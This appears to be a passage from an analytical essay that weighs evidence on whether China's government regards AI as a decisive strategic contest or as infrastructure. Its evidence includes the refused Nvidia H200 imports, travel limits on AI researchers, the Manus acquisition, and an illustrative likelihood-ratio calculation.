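The most convincing explanation is that Beijing is protecting a market for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Lennart Heim, a specialist in computing power who has worked at the research organisation RAND, favours this reading. It explains the details of the policy better than the alternatives do. Officials reportedly considered tying imports to purchases of Chinese chips, then let companies use Nvidia chips for training but asked them to buy domestic ones for inference. Chinese chips are weakest at training. They are closer to adequate for inference, which also has more customers.

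Huang has always argued that bans on Nvidia would help its Chinese competitors. Beijing is acting as if it agrees with him.

However, if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, keeping Nvidia out doesn't increase Huawei's sales this year and only leaves China with fewer chips. Protection makes sense as a longer-term investment in China's chip industry. Engineers who have to use Huawei's chips will write software for them and report what breaks, which gradually weakens Nvidia's hold on developers. Chipmakers can also borrow and build more confidently if they know their customers won't return to Nvidia as soon as Washington permits it.

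Fear of dependence is the next best explanation. Officials were probably less worried about running out of chips than about companies staying tied to Nvidia's software and putting off the switch to Chinese chips. They did have reason to worry about supply, since Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July, approved the H200 in December and restricted rented chips eleven months later. But a customer who fears losing a supplier usually stocks up while it can, and Beijing held back purchases instead.

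A narrower fear is that Nvidia's chips could be shut down remotely, which would justify refusing them altogether. The CAC's summons shows that at least one agency took this seriously or wanted to appear to. The fear had some basis, since American lawmakers had proposed requiring chips to verify their location. But if officials believed the chips contained a switch, it would be odd to let Alibaba and DeepSeek train their most important models on them. It would also be odd to let labs rely on data centres abroad, which Washington can cut off without a switch. The fear explains a ban on Nvidia chips in government offices much better than a limit on how many ByteDance may buy.

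Bargaining probably played some part. Trump wanted the sales to go ahead and the US government collected a quarter of their value, so Beijing could hope to trade its permission for something better, such as Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment. But there is little sign that it tried to make such a trade. When a reporter asked the foreign ministry on 23 November whether Beijing was in talks to buy less advanced American chips, the spokesperson said only that China had already made clear its position on US export controls, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. By contrast, China openly uses other goods as leverage. On 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and a commerce ministry researcher told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that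 Beijing had "many options" for retaliating later.

Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that Huang's return was a "huge victory" for the Chinese because it proved that Trump believed in selling them technology. That would hardly be a victory if Beijing wanted no American chips, so it seems more likely that Beijing wants to be able to buy them while deciding how many, for what, and when to stop.

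The last explanation is that Chinese leaders were insulted. On 15 July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that China was getting Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and that the US aimed to sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August, citing unnamed people, that some senior leaders found this insulting and that regulators had responded by discouraging H20 purchases. The remarks may well explain why officials acted so quickly that summer, but they are a poor explanation for limits on a different and much better chip more than a year later. The insult is also hard to separate from the strategic worry, because Lutnick had said openly that the US wanted Chinese developers to depend on its technology.

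These motives are mostly compatible. The CAC could worry about backdoors while the NDRC wanted orders for Huawei and the companies lobbied for more chips. The pauses followed by small approvals look more like a compromise among these groups than one plan.

### Patience, but for what?

Refusing computing power is hard to reconcile with a belief that the next two years will decide everything. A government that believed this would accept the H200s, give them to its two or three best labs and leave support for Huawei until later. It could even support Huawei at the same time by requiring companies to buy a Chinese chip for each American one. Chinese labs are close to the position where extra chips would help most, because they have good engineers and publish strong models but train them on far less compute than American labs can use.

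Beijing let in some Nvidia chips and reserved them for training, which suggests that officials care about frontier AI. But they reportedly kept the labs waiting for a few hundred thousand more chips that would have helped a great deal, so they seem to care more about the domestic chip industry.

The refusal is also hard to explain under the infrastructure view. AI spreads faster when it is cheap to run, and a shortage of inference chips makes it more expensive for the factories and hospitals that the AI+ initiative is meant to reach. A government that wanted the widest possible use of AI by 2027 would have welcomed Nvidia's chips. The policy fits the infrastructure view only if Beijing is willing to give up some adoption now for cheap domestic chips in the 2030s.

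A government that thought the first country to reach advanced AI would win, but expected the contest in ten or fifteen years, would also give up some training runs in 2026 to build a chip industry that Washington couldn't shut down. So the refusal is good evidence about how soon Beijing expects AI to matter most, but poor evidence about whether it expects being first to be decisive.

A government that expected the contest within two years would have been perhaps a quarter as likely to hold back these purchases as one with the infrastructure view. That ratio would be lower if labs hadn't been able to rent chips abroad. A government that expected the contest much later would have been about as likely to hold them back as one with the infrastructure view. If we give these two versions of the decisive view equal weight, the overall likelihood ratio is about 0.6, which modestly favours the infrastructure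 view.

For most of the time that Beijing was refusing the chips, the Malaysian data centres were still available. If Washington enforces its November rule and Nvidia resumes shipments, Beijing will face the same choice, but refusing will hurt Chinese labs much more. Keeping the H200s out while its best labs lost their rented Blackwells would be far stronger evidence than the refusal so far that Beijing doesn't expect the next couple of years to be decisive. Letting them in would be harder to interpret, because a government might do that whether or not it expected those years to be decisive, once the shortage became bad enough.

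## Why are some AI researchers kept from travelling abroad?

Chinese officials most likely limit AI researchers' travel to keep foreign companies from hiring them or learning what they know. In 2025 officials also feared that the United States might arrest some of the researchers. No agency appears to have published the restrictions, so almost everything outsiders know about them comes from unnamed people who spoke to a few foreign news organisations.

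### From advice to approval

The Wall Street Journal published the first major report of the travel guidance on 28 February 2025, about five weeks after DeepSeek released R1. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the authorities were telling leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. Executives in AI and robotics were to visit the US and its allies only when necessary. They also had to tell officials before they left and report afterwards on what they had done and whom they had met, according to The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. The Decoder adds that the guidance came from authorities in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang province, and that there was no formal ban.

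The Journal reported that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that month, and that the founder of another start-up had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. The second case is better evidence that Beijing restricts travel, since Liang may have had his own reasons for staying at home.

In March 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* reported that DeepSeek's executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely, citing three people familiar with the company. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, was holding key employees' passports, according to NDTV's summary of the report. Two other people told The Information that the government of Zhejiang, where High-Flyer has its headquarters, was screening would-be investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders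 in person.

The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* points out that it is unclear whether DeepSeek or the government ordered the travel restrictions, or how many of the company's roughly 130 employees they affected. If the company acted alone, the episode reveals little about the state. But NDTV says the reported purpose was to protect trade secrets and possibly state secrets. A private company doesn't normally decide what counts as a state secret, so officials were probably involved. NDTV also claims that Xi's administration had labelled DeepSeek a "national treasure", but The Information's reporters seem to have used the phrase as their own description.

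Bloomberg's report of May 2026, carried by The Straits Times, is the first to describe a requirement for government approval of foreign travel at several private firms. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their trips, but now certain people needed permission. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Bloomberg's sources didn't know how many people this would affect, how senior they would be or which roles officials might add. The industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

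Some later accounts made the policy sound broader. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says that top researchers across the industry are surrendering their passports, and suggests that the controls may reach several thousand people. Bloomberg mentioned confiscated passports only at state-owned firms and gave no number.

In late September, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the requirement to some spouses and children. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that relatives of certain AI and chip executives now need Beijing's approval even for short trips. Two of the sources said officials had already notified several people. It was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone on the list.

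The three news organisations describe a similar tightening over 19 months, so the restrictions are very probably real. Their extent is much less certain, because Bloomberg did not name anyone who had needed approval and nobody has reported how often officials refuse it.

### What the law allows

A new State Council regulation on leaving and entering China, Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. Many foreign reports connected it with the curbs on AI researchers. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other agencies may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules, such as those on exporting technology, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Article 4 limits other exit bans to between six months and three years but sets no limit for this one, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and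 Entry Administration* (2026). Officials must normally explain a ban in writing, but under Article 6 they need not tell the person at all if doing so could affect national security.

Order No. 841 doesn't explain the approval requirement that Bloomberg described. That requirement began about four months before the order and applies to people who haven't broken any rule. The lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) say in *841 号令深度解读* that the order adds no general system of approval for leaving the country.

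China's National Immigration Administration said that the new exit-entry rules would not affect ordinary travel for tourism, study or business, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026). But officials will have wide discretion over what "may endanger" technological security. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that people could face bans without even the procedural protections in the rules.

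The order could still affect AI researchers. An engineer who explained an unpublished training method to a foreign lab might be exporting restricted technology without a licence, and the draft export catalogue would restrict more of what such engineers know. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, overseas investment rules that took effect in July 2026 already limit sending technical staff abroad or training people across borders if this involves prohibited exports.

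The approval requirement may rest on an older law that lets the authorities stop anyone who "may endanger national security or interests" from leaving the country. Or it may be window guidance (informal official instructions) to companies, with no specific legal basis.

### The Manus founders

Reporters have named only two people as unable to leave China, both founders of Manus, and their case is different. Xiao Hong set up the company behind Manus in China in 2022. Its product is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as online research and building software. In July 2025 Manus moved its office from Beijing to Singapore. That December Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion and said it would shut down Manus's operations in China. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese authorities quickly announced a review, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

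In March 2026 the NDRC summoned Xiao and Ji Yichao, Manus's chief scientist, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. The Financial Times reported that officials questioned them about possible violations of investment rules, then told them not to leave the country during the review. Three people told the newspaper about the summons and two told it about the exit ban, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition*. The founders could still travel within China.

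The NDRC prohibited the deal on 27 April without publishing a detailed explanation. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September, led by Xiao, Ji and a third founder, according to Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione*. It is not publicly clear whether Xiao and Ji may now leave China.

Chinese authorities routinely hold people in the country during investigations, so this exit ban is weak evidence of how they view AI. Their decision to undo the sale is stronger evidence. Manus had built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Beijing was mainly recovering a team skilled at building applications. A government can want to keep such a team without believing that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others.

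Bloomberg's sources said the travel policy wasn't necessarily connected with Manus, though the sale had made officials more afraid of losing technology and talent. In late April the NDRC and other central agencies also told leading AI firms, including Moonshot and ByteDance, to turn down American capital unless they had clearance, according to The Next Web. Zhejiang province had started similar screening of DeepSeek's potential investors a year earlier.

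### An old practice in a new industry

China has long controlled travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and state-firm executives, as part of a much wider system. Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities increasingly make lower-level public employees, including school and hospital workers, hand in their passports. The authorities say this prevents corruption and leaks of state secrets.

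Many people with no access to secrets also face restrictions. In dozens of places that officials associate with online fraud or illegal emigration, passport applicants need extra documents and sometimes the approval of several police and Party offices. Tibetans and Uyghurs face far harsher limits, and in 2016 the authorities in Xinjiang confiscated every passport they had issued there. Courts also impose exit bans, of which there were 53,000 in the most recent year on record, nearly all in civil cases, according to the encyclopedia article *Exit bans in China*.

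China's requirement that private AI researchers get permission to go on holiday abroad is much weaker evidence that the government considers their work exceptional than the same rule would be in the United States. There it would be a drastic break with normal practice, whereas the Chinese state restricts many people's travel for many reasons. Even the rule on families has precedents. Relatives of nuclear scientists and of executives at state firms face similar limits, and Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China’s exit bans targeting human rights defenders* (2026) describes de facto bans on activists' relatives.

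Officials now extend the controls to private AI firms and select people individually. A state company can collect the passports of everyone above a certain grade, but to list AI researchers by importance, someone in government has to find out who contributes most at DeepSeek or Alibaba. That takes some effort, which suggests officials think a fairly small number of people would be hard to replace.

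### Secrets, salaries and arrests

Fear of leaks explains why officials wanted to question people returning from abroad. It explains the travel restrictions less well, since an engineer can also give away a secret on a video call or to a visitor in Hangzhou.

Recruitment by foreign companies better explains the later rules. Meta had offered some AI researchers bonuses of $100 million, and one founder claimed to have been offered $1.25 billion over about four years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that such salaries made it "hardly surprising" that China wanted to stop people leaving. The restrictions on families also make more sense on this account. Most spouses and children know nothing about training models, but a researcher is much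 less likely to take a job in California if their family can't come too.

The third fear was that a foreign government might detain a Chinese executive to gain leverage over Beijing. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive, at Washington's request in 2018, and she couldn't go home for almost three years. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* reports that officials had her case in mind. This fear would explain the 2025 advice to avoid the United States and its allies, but not why people would need approval for overseas travel in general, as Bloomberg reported in 2026. If arrest were the main worry, officials could have kept warning people away from particular countries.

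### Why guard engineers but not weights?

The travel controls can seem to contradict China's tolerance of open release. DeepSeek restricted its researchers' travel within weeks of publishing R1 for anyone to download.

DeepSeek still has its model after an American lab downloads a copy, but it loses an engineer if that lab hires one away. The engineer also knows things that outsiders can't easily learn from the weights, such as which mixtures of training data worked, which promising ideas failed and how to keep thousands of chips running together. This knowledge is especially valuable to Chinese labs because they have too little computing power to spend it repeating failed experiments. A published model also becomes outdated within months, while the people who made it can go on to make the next one.

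Liang has drawn the same distinction in business. He published DeepSeek's models but made investors promise not to poach its employees or fund competing companies those employees might start, according to *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*, in the newsletter Tech Buzz China. The newsletter argues that open release also helps DeepSeek keep its staff, because researchers win recognition they would struggle to get at a closed lab.

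The government's controls, unlike Liang's condition, apply only at the border. Researchers still move between Chinese companies, so what one lab learns can spread to others. This helps diffusion more than secrecy, although a government with the decisive view might also allow it if it wanted several strong labs.

### How much the restrictions reveal

A government with the decisive view would almost certainly want to keep its best AI researchers at home. One with the infrastructure view would have less reason to, especially if it accepted Ding's argument that a country benefits more from many competent engineers than from a few brilliant ones. But it might well restrict their travel anyway, given China's long history of travel controls. The restrictions also cover chip executives, and the 2025 advice extended to robotics, so officials are treating AI as one sensitive industry among several.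 If a government with the infrastructure view is about two-thirds as likely to impose these limits as one with the decisive view, the likelihood ratio is about 1.5, which slightly favours the decisive view.

The policy's drawbacks strengthen that reading a little. Tom's Hardware points out that ambitious engineers may now leave earlier in their careers, before officials put them on the list, and that Chinese researchers abroad may decide not to return. China has gained a lot from those who returned, such as Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles in 2020 for the lavishly funded Beijing institute for general AI. Researchers considering the same move today have to weigh the risk that they couldn't leave again.

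These losses would build up over many years, while keeping today's best researchers helps immediately. A government that expected the AI contest to be decided soon would accept that trade more readily than one that expected AI's benefits to arrive over decades. But Chinese security agencies accepted similar losses with nuclear scientists long before anyone worried about AGI, and they may not have thought much about recruitment this time either.

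The ratio also depends heavily on how many people are on the list. Restricting a few dozen founders and chief scientists would modestly extend what China already does to the heads of state companies, but restricting thousands of working engineers would hurt recruitment across the industry, and officials would need a much stronger reason to do it. Outsiders may be able to estimate the number from attendance at the big machine-learning conferences abroad, where Chinese labs usually send the people who wrote the papers.

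## Could a government that thought AI decisive act in the same way?

A government that thought AI decisive would have done most of what Beijing has done if it was short of chips or expected the contest to come in the 2030s. Turning away Nvidia chips is the hardest act to reconcile with that belief, though even that would make sense to a sufficiently patient government. How much we can infer about Beijing's beliefs therefore depends on how much of its conduct other causes can explain.

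### What outsiders can infer

Specialists on Chinese foreign policy have worked on this problem longer than AI analysts have. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions*, written in about 2019, sorts the public evidence into what Chinese leaders say, what they build and what they do, which analysts can check against each other. For example, Xi pledged in 2015 that China would not militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but satellite images soon showed it doing so.

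But what a state builds can mislead too. The same essay asks why China needs several aircraft carriers when the wars it mainly prepares for would take place within range of its air bases. China may be building them partly because the navy competes with the army and air force for money, so an analyst who took every carrier as a sign of grand strategy might be wrong.

Scholars disagree about how much to rely on official texts. The Scholar's Stage's *The World That China Wants (Part I)* argues that Party leaders are remarkably open about their ambitions because they have to guide their own cadres. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American national security magazine, adds that major Party documents are produced through formal coordination across the system. But the Australian Department of Defence's *The Looking Glass* (2022) quotes the analysts Jessica Batke and Oliver Melton, who warn that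 close readings often fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions. They add that ideology is usually only one of several causes of a policy.

If the first group is right, the view that AI is decisive appears in none of the central texts, which is some evidence against the idea that Beijing secretly holds it. But the texts can be read differently. The Jamestown Foundation finds a drive for AGI in the same documents, and thinks diffusion is meant to sustain the Party's legitimacy and make money.

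Oriana Skylar Mastro argues in *Problems with Revisionism* that outsiders can learn a great deal about a state's current intentions but less about its future ones, because the state has not formed them yet. This applies well to AI, since Beijing may not yet have decided what it would do with a model that could design its own successor.

### A follower short of chips

Perhaps China behaves as it does because it is behind and short of computing power, whatever its leaders believe. Qian says the volume of advanced chips and memory is the binding constraint on Chinese AI, and China's abundant electricity can't make up for the shortage. The shortage also makes it harder to bring researchers home from the United States. They would have less freedom to try out ideas, and would earn about an eighth as much.

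The effects were visible by late November 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu had allegedly delayed its releases for lack of chips. The best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index of model performance, against 65 for the best American one. A country in that position might well hold on to its engineers and publish models that it lacks the chips to run for users.

Such a government might also look for a cheaper route to AGI, such as brain-inspired systems. William Hannas of CSET estimated that 30% to 40% of the Chinese government's spending on AGI may go to such alternatives, according to The Washington Times (2025). He based this on the number of funding items he had seen and said that nobody knows the exact sums, so the estimate is little more than an informed guess.

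The main problem with this explanation is that a government doing all it could would have taken the H200s. American chip controls also can't explain why, according to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the government spent only $300 million after the 2017 AI plan on an "AI megaproject" that turned out to be dozens of small research projects, because the controls came later. The industry ministry's funding round for AGI, after 2023, aimed at data centres with just 1,024 chips. China was short of advanced chips by then, but not short enough to explain so small a target, since by one estimate it added more than a million AI chips in 2024.

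The early megaproject is only limited evidence, since few people anywhere in 2018 expected large language models to become so capable. The 1,024-chip target is stronger evidence.

Poor countries can also concentrate their resources. ChinaTalk notes that Xi likes to invoke "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced China's atomic bomb in 1964, its hydrogen bomb in 1967 and its first satellite in 1970. China was much poorer then, and much further behind the United States, than it is now. Its leaders kept the bomb programme going anyway because they thought the country's survival might depend on it. In early 2025, ChinaTalk found no comparable effort to build AGI.

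An essay in American Affairs argues that the emphasis on diffusion reflects a sincere judgement about where AI's benefits will come from, rather than a decision to settle for less than the frontier. The judgement could be sincere and also convenient while chips are scarce. If Chinese labs had plenty of good chips and Beijing still spread them thinly, it would be hard to explain the policy by scarcity.

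### A contest in the 2030s

Beijing might think AI will be decisive, but only years from now. Rinehart cites an account of China's 2024 legislative session that says most delegates regarded AGI as a distant goal, though some had supported an AGI moonshot a year earlier. Delegates don't set AI policy, but their views were probably close to respectable opinion at the time.

In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025), Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council divides opinion on AI and national security into three camps. Sprinters hold the decisive view and expect AGI soon, marathoners are close to the infrastructure view, and sceptics compare the excitement to the dot-com bubble. Webster finds few sprinters in China apart from DeepSeek, and says Chinese policy arguably endorses the idea of a marathon. But a government can expect a long contest and still think the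 winner will dominate.

This explanation accounts for the refused chips better than any other version of the decisive view. It also answers Harry Krejsa's question of why Xi puts up with an American lead, since a lead in 2026 matters much less if the contest comes in 2036.

But it is hard to tell from the record so far whether Beijing expects the contest to come later or sees AI as infrastructure, like electricity. The two views should lead to different responses to surprises. If an American lab suddenly seemed close to AGI, a government that had expected the contest later would hurry, while one that saw AI as infrastructure would have less reason to.

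Anthropic's Mythos was a small test of this in April 2026. It reportedly worried Chinese officials, but by November they still hadn't approved large-scale imports of the H200. That is a slow response for a government that thought a decisive AI contest was now closer. The test is imperfect because Mythos alarmed officials mainly as a cyber weapon, which a government would fear whether or not it thought AI decisive.

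### Many agencies and the plan of 2017

Beijing may not hold a single belief about AI. The best comparison is China's AI plan of 2017, which most foreign analysts saw as a "unified, whole-of-government effort", according to a report for the US Congress. Jinghan Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argues that almost the opposite was true. By the end of 2016, fourteen provinces had already issued 20 AI plans. All fourteen issued more after the State Council announced its own plan, and many of these continued or modified existing provincial projects, which could attract central money under a new label.

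The provinces' targets show little coordination. The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020. Shanghai planned for 100 billion and Sichuan for 50 billion, so those two alone would have met the national target. Eleven provinces together planned for 344 billion. One widely cited estimate put the industry's actual size in 2019 at 57 billion.

The central government was divided as well. Zeng describes the NDRC, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator fighting over AI policy. The 2017 plan placed its implementation office in the science ministry, and some observers saw the plan as that ministry's attempt to assert its power.

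Much of the provincial enthusiasm for AI in 2018 was competition for subsidies and companies, though an observer could have mistaken it for a country mobilising for a geopolitical contest. Provinces have again set outsized targets for AI+. They respond to nearly any slogan from the centre, so the targets are weak evidence of whether the centre's motive was growth or rivalry.

Zeng also thought foreigners greatly exaggerated China's progress in AI. DeepSeek and Kimi K3 have made that claim less convincing, but the argument about motives doesn't depend on it.

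In *China's AI Development Trajectory* (2025), Adam Bartley argues that China is moving from "fragmented authoritarianism", in which agencies and provinces bargain over policy, towards treating AI as a matter of national security. He says the Party is asserting more direct control while local governments and firms face pressure to comply, though he calls the result a hybrid. Much of what happened in 2026 supports him. A central agency undid the Manus sale, and two ministries wrote the draft export rules together. But the stop-start approvals for the H200 look like the old bargaining.

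Divisions within the government don't weaken every inference equally. A Shanghai commission can hand out vouchers without consulting Xi, but Trump personally approved the H200 sales, so Xi almost certainly knew that China was turning most of the chips away. Even if the policy began as a compromise between ministries, he let it stand. The best evidence of a shared belief would be an agency giving up something it wanted for a common goal. For example, if the NDRC accepted fewer orders for Huawei so that DeepSeek could train a larger model, it would be much harder to argue that everyone was just pursuing their own interests.

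### A hidden programme

Some analysts suspect that Beijing's public conduct is misleading because the real effort is secret. In a newsletter post, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joseph Webster suggests that the effort may be hidden at a military complex in south-west Beijing. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. A nearby lake could cool a data centre and partly mask its heat.

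Webster concedes that he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that a covert programme would conceal it. That is true, but the lack of evidence doesn't support the theory, because a large and secretive military headquarters would look the same with or without a data centre under it.

The physical requirements are better evidence than the site that a secret project is possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that could supply this much, so a state could plausibly generate the power away from the public grid. In 100 days the chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the threshold in Beijing's draft export rules. Foreign governments might not notice quickly, since the United States and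 its allies, according to CSET, lack a reliable system for tracking China's progress in AI.

People and suppliers would be harder to hide than electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, accidental leaks and whistleblowers among the ways to detect such a project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers' documents, infrared images, news reports and social media posts. Both are about monitoring a treaty, but an intelligence agency could use most of these methods without one.

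A secret cluster would also need a supply of chips. A hundred thousand is about half the number of H200s that Beijing was reportedly prepared to let into the whole country. A government building such a cluster would have had a strong reason to approve the rest, because diverting part of a large legal shipment is much easier than smuggling chips. Its refusal counts against a large hidden programme, but not against a small research team.

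### Leaders who have not decided

Finally, Chinese leaders may not have made up their minds. Graham Webster thinks they haven't, at least about openness. In 2014 Xi said that development was the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's main regulation on generative AI requires the state to give the two equal emphasis. Officials must therefore pursue both under a doctrine that doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

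Chinese leaders also change course. The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang (2022) told a US congressional commission that they, including Xi, are often unsure how to reach a goal, and that they overreach and later retreat. Their treatment of private technology companies is an example. ChinaTalk's Skeptic recalls that Premier Li Keqiang courted Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013. Regulators later turned on the company, and by 2025 the leadership was courting founders again. Anyone who inferred a settled belief from one of those periods would have been wrong within a few years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes AI policy as moving in cycles too, so Beijing's conduct in 2026 may be one phase.

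Tan (2026) observes in *China wants the world to use its AI* that China spent four decades learning from the world and must now decide how much to share. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible outcomes once a Chinese lab has a model as capable as Mythos. In the first, Z.ai publishes the model and the Party tightens licensing afterwards. In the second, officials arrange access for selected organisations, as Anthropic did. In the third, the model stays inside labs and ministries, out of public view. The draft export rules would allow Beijing to choose any of the three.

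Beijing may not see much need to choose between developing frontier AI and spreading its use. In *China is betting on spreading AI*, Diana Choyleva (2026) argues that China is showing it can do both.

Indecision is easy to overuse as an explanation, because a government that is keeping its options open could do almost anything. Such a government should still avoid commitments that are hard to reverse, and Beijing mostly has. It can withdraw window guidance with a phone call and stop granting automatic licences. It can't take back published weights, but they are out of date within months. Indecision would be hard to defend as an explanation if Beijing assigned most of the country's best chips to one laboratory for several years, or passed a law guaranteeing firms the right to publish their models.

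### An illustrative calculation

A numerical example shows how much these explanations matter. Each likelihood ratio in it is the probability of a piece of evidence under the decisive view divided by its probability under the infrastructure view. The ratios are illustrative rather than measured. We multiply the starting odds, which are 1 if the two views are equally likely, by each ratio in turn.

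| Act | Constraint ignored | Constraint allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| AI+ initiative | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Open release of models | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Refused Nvidia chips | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Travel limits | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Export controls | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Final odds | 0.32 | 1.29 |
| Probability of the decisive view | 24% | 56% |

The odds in the first column are 0.84 × 0.375 × 0.4 × 1.6 × 1.6, or about 0.32. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which is 0.32 ÷ 1.32, or about 24%.

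The second column covers the same acts as the first, but its ratios allow for two facts. China's models are behind, so a government with the decisive view would lose less by letting firms publish them. Beijing also wants a domestic chip industry for reasons that don't depend on what it thinks of AGI, so a government with either belief might turn Nvidia away. In 2025 it was publicly pressing firms to use Chinese technology, and Reuters found affiliates of the armed forces seeking and using Huawei's chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Allowing for both facts doubles two of the ratios, which quadruples the odds of the decisive view and moves it from unlikely to slightly more likely than not.

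The result also depends on other assumptions. The 0.84 for AI+ is based on the assumption that a government with the decisive view would want the customers and data almost as much as one with the infrastructure view. The 1.6 for export controls includes the new power to stop exports but not the lenient terms for open source, which would bring the ratio close to one. Weighing each act separately gave ratios of 0.5 for AI+, 0.75 for open release, 0.6 for the refused chips, 1.5 for travel limits and 1 for export controls. Together, those ratios make the decisive view about 25% likely, even though they already allow for some constraint.

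Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the acts are independent given what Beijing believes, and they are not. Fear of losing technology, which the Manus sale made worse, probably contributed to both the travel limits and the export controls. Open release and the refusal of Nvidia chips both help Huawei. Counting two acts with the same cause as separate evidence makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

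The next table shows what happens if we count each of these pairs as a single act, using whichever ratio is further from one. It also shows the effect of three other changes, each made separately.

| Change to the example | Constraint ignored | Constraint allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% |
| Each related pair counted once | 34% | 50% |
| Ratio of 1 for export controls | 17% | 45% |
| Absence of a visible AGI project added, at 0.6 | 16% | 44% |
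| Starting probability of 20%, not 50% | 7% | 24% |

Counting each pair once brings both answers closer to even odds. This probably overcorrects, because the causes overlap only partly, but it shows that the five acts provide much less evidence than five independent acts would. Allowing for constraint still raises the probability of the decisive view in every row, and by a lot in most rows.

The example also assumes that Beijing holds one of two beliefs. If Xi hasn't decided, or if the security minister and the planning agency disagree, then the 56% only describes which of two imaginary governments, each with one settled belief, would have been more likely to act as the real one did, not the probability that "Beijing" believes anything.
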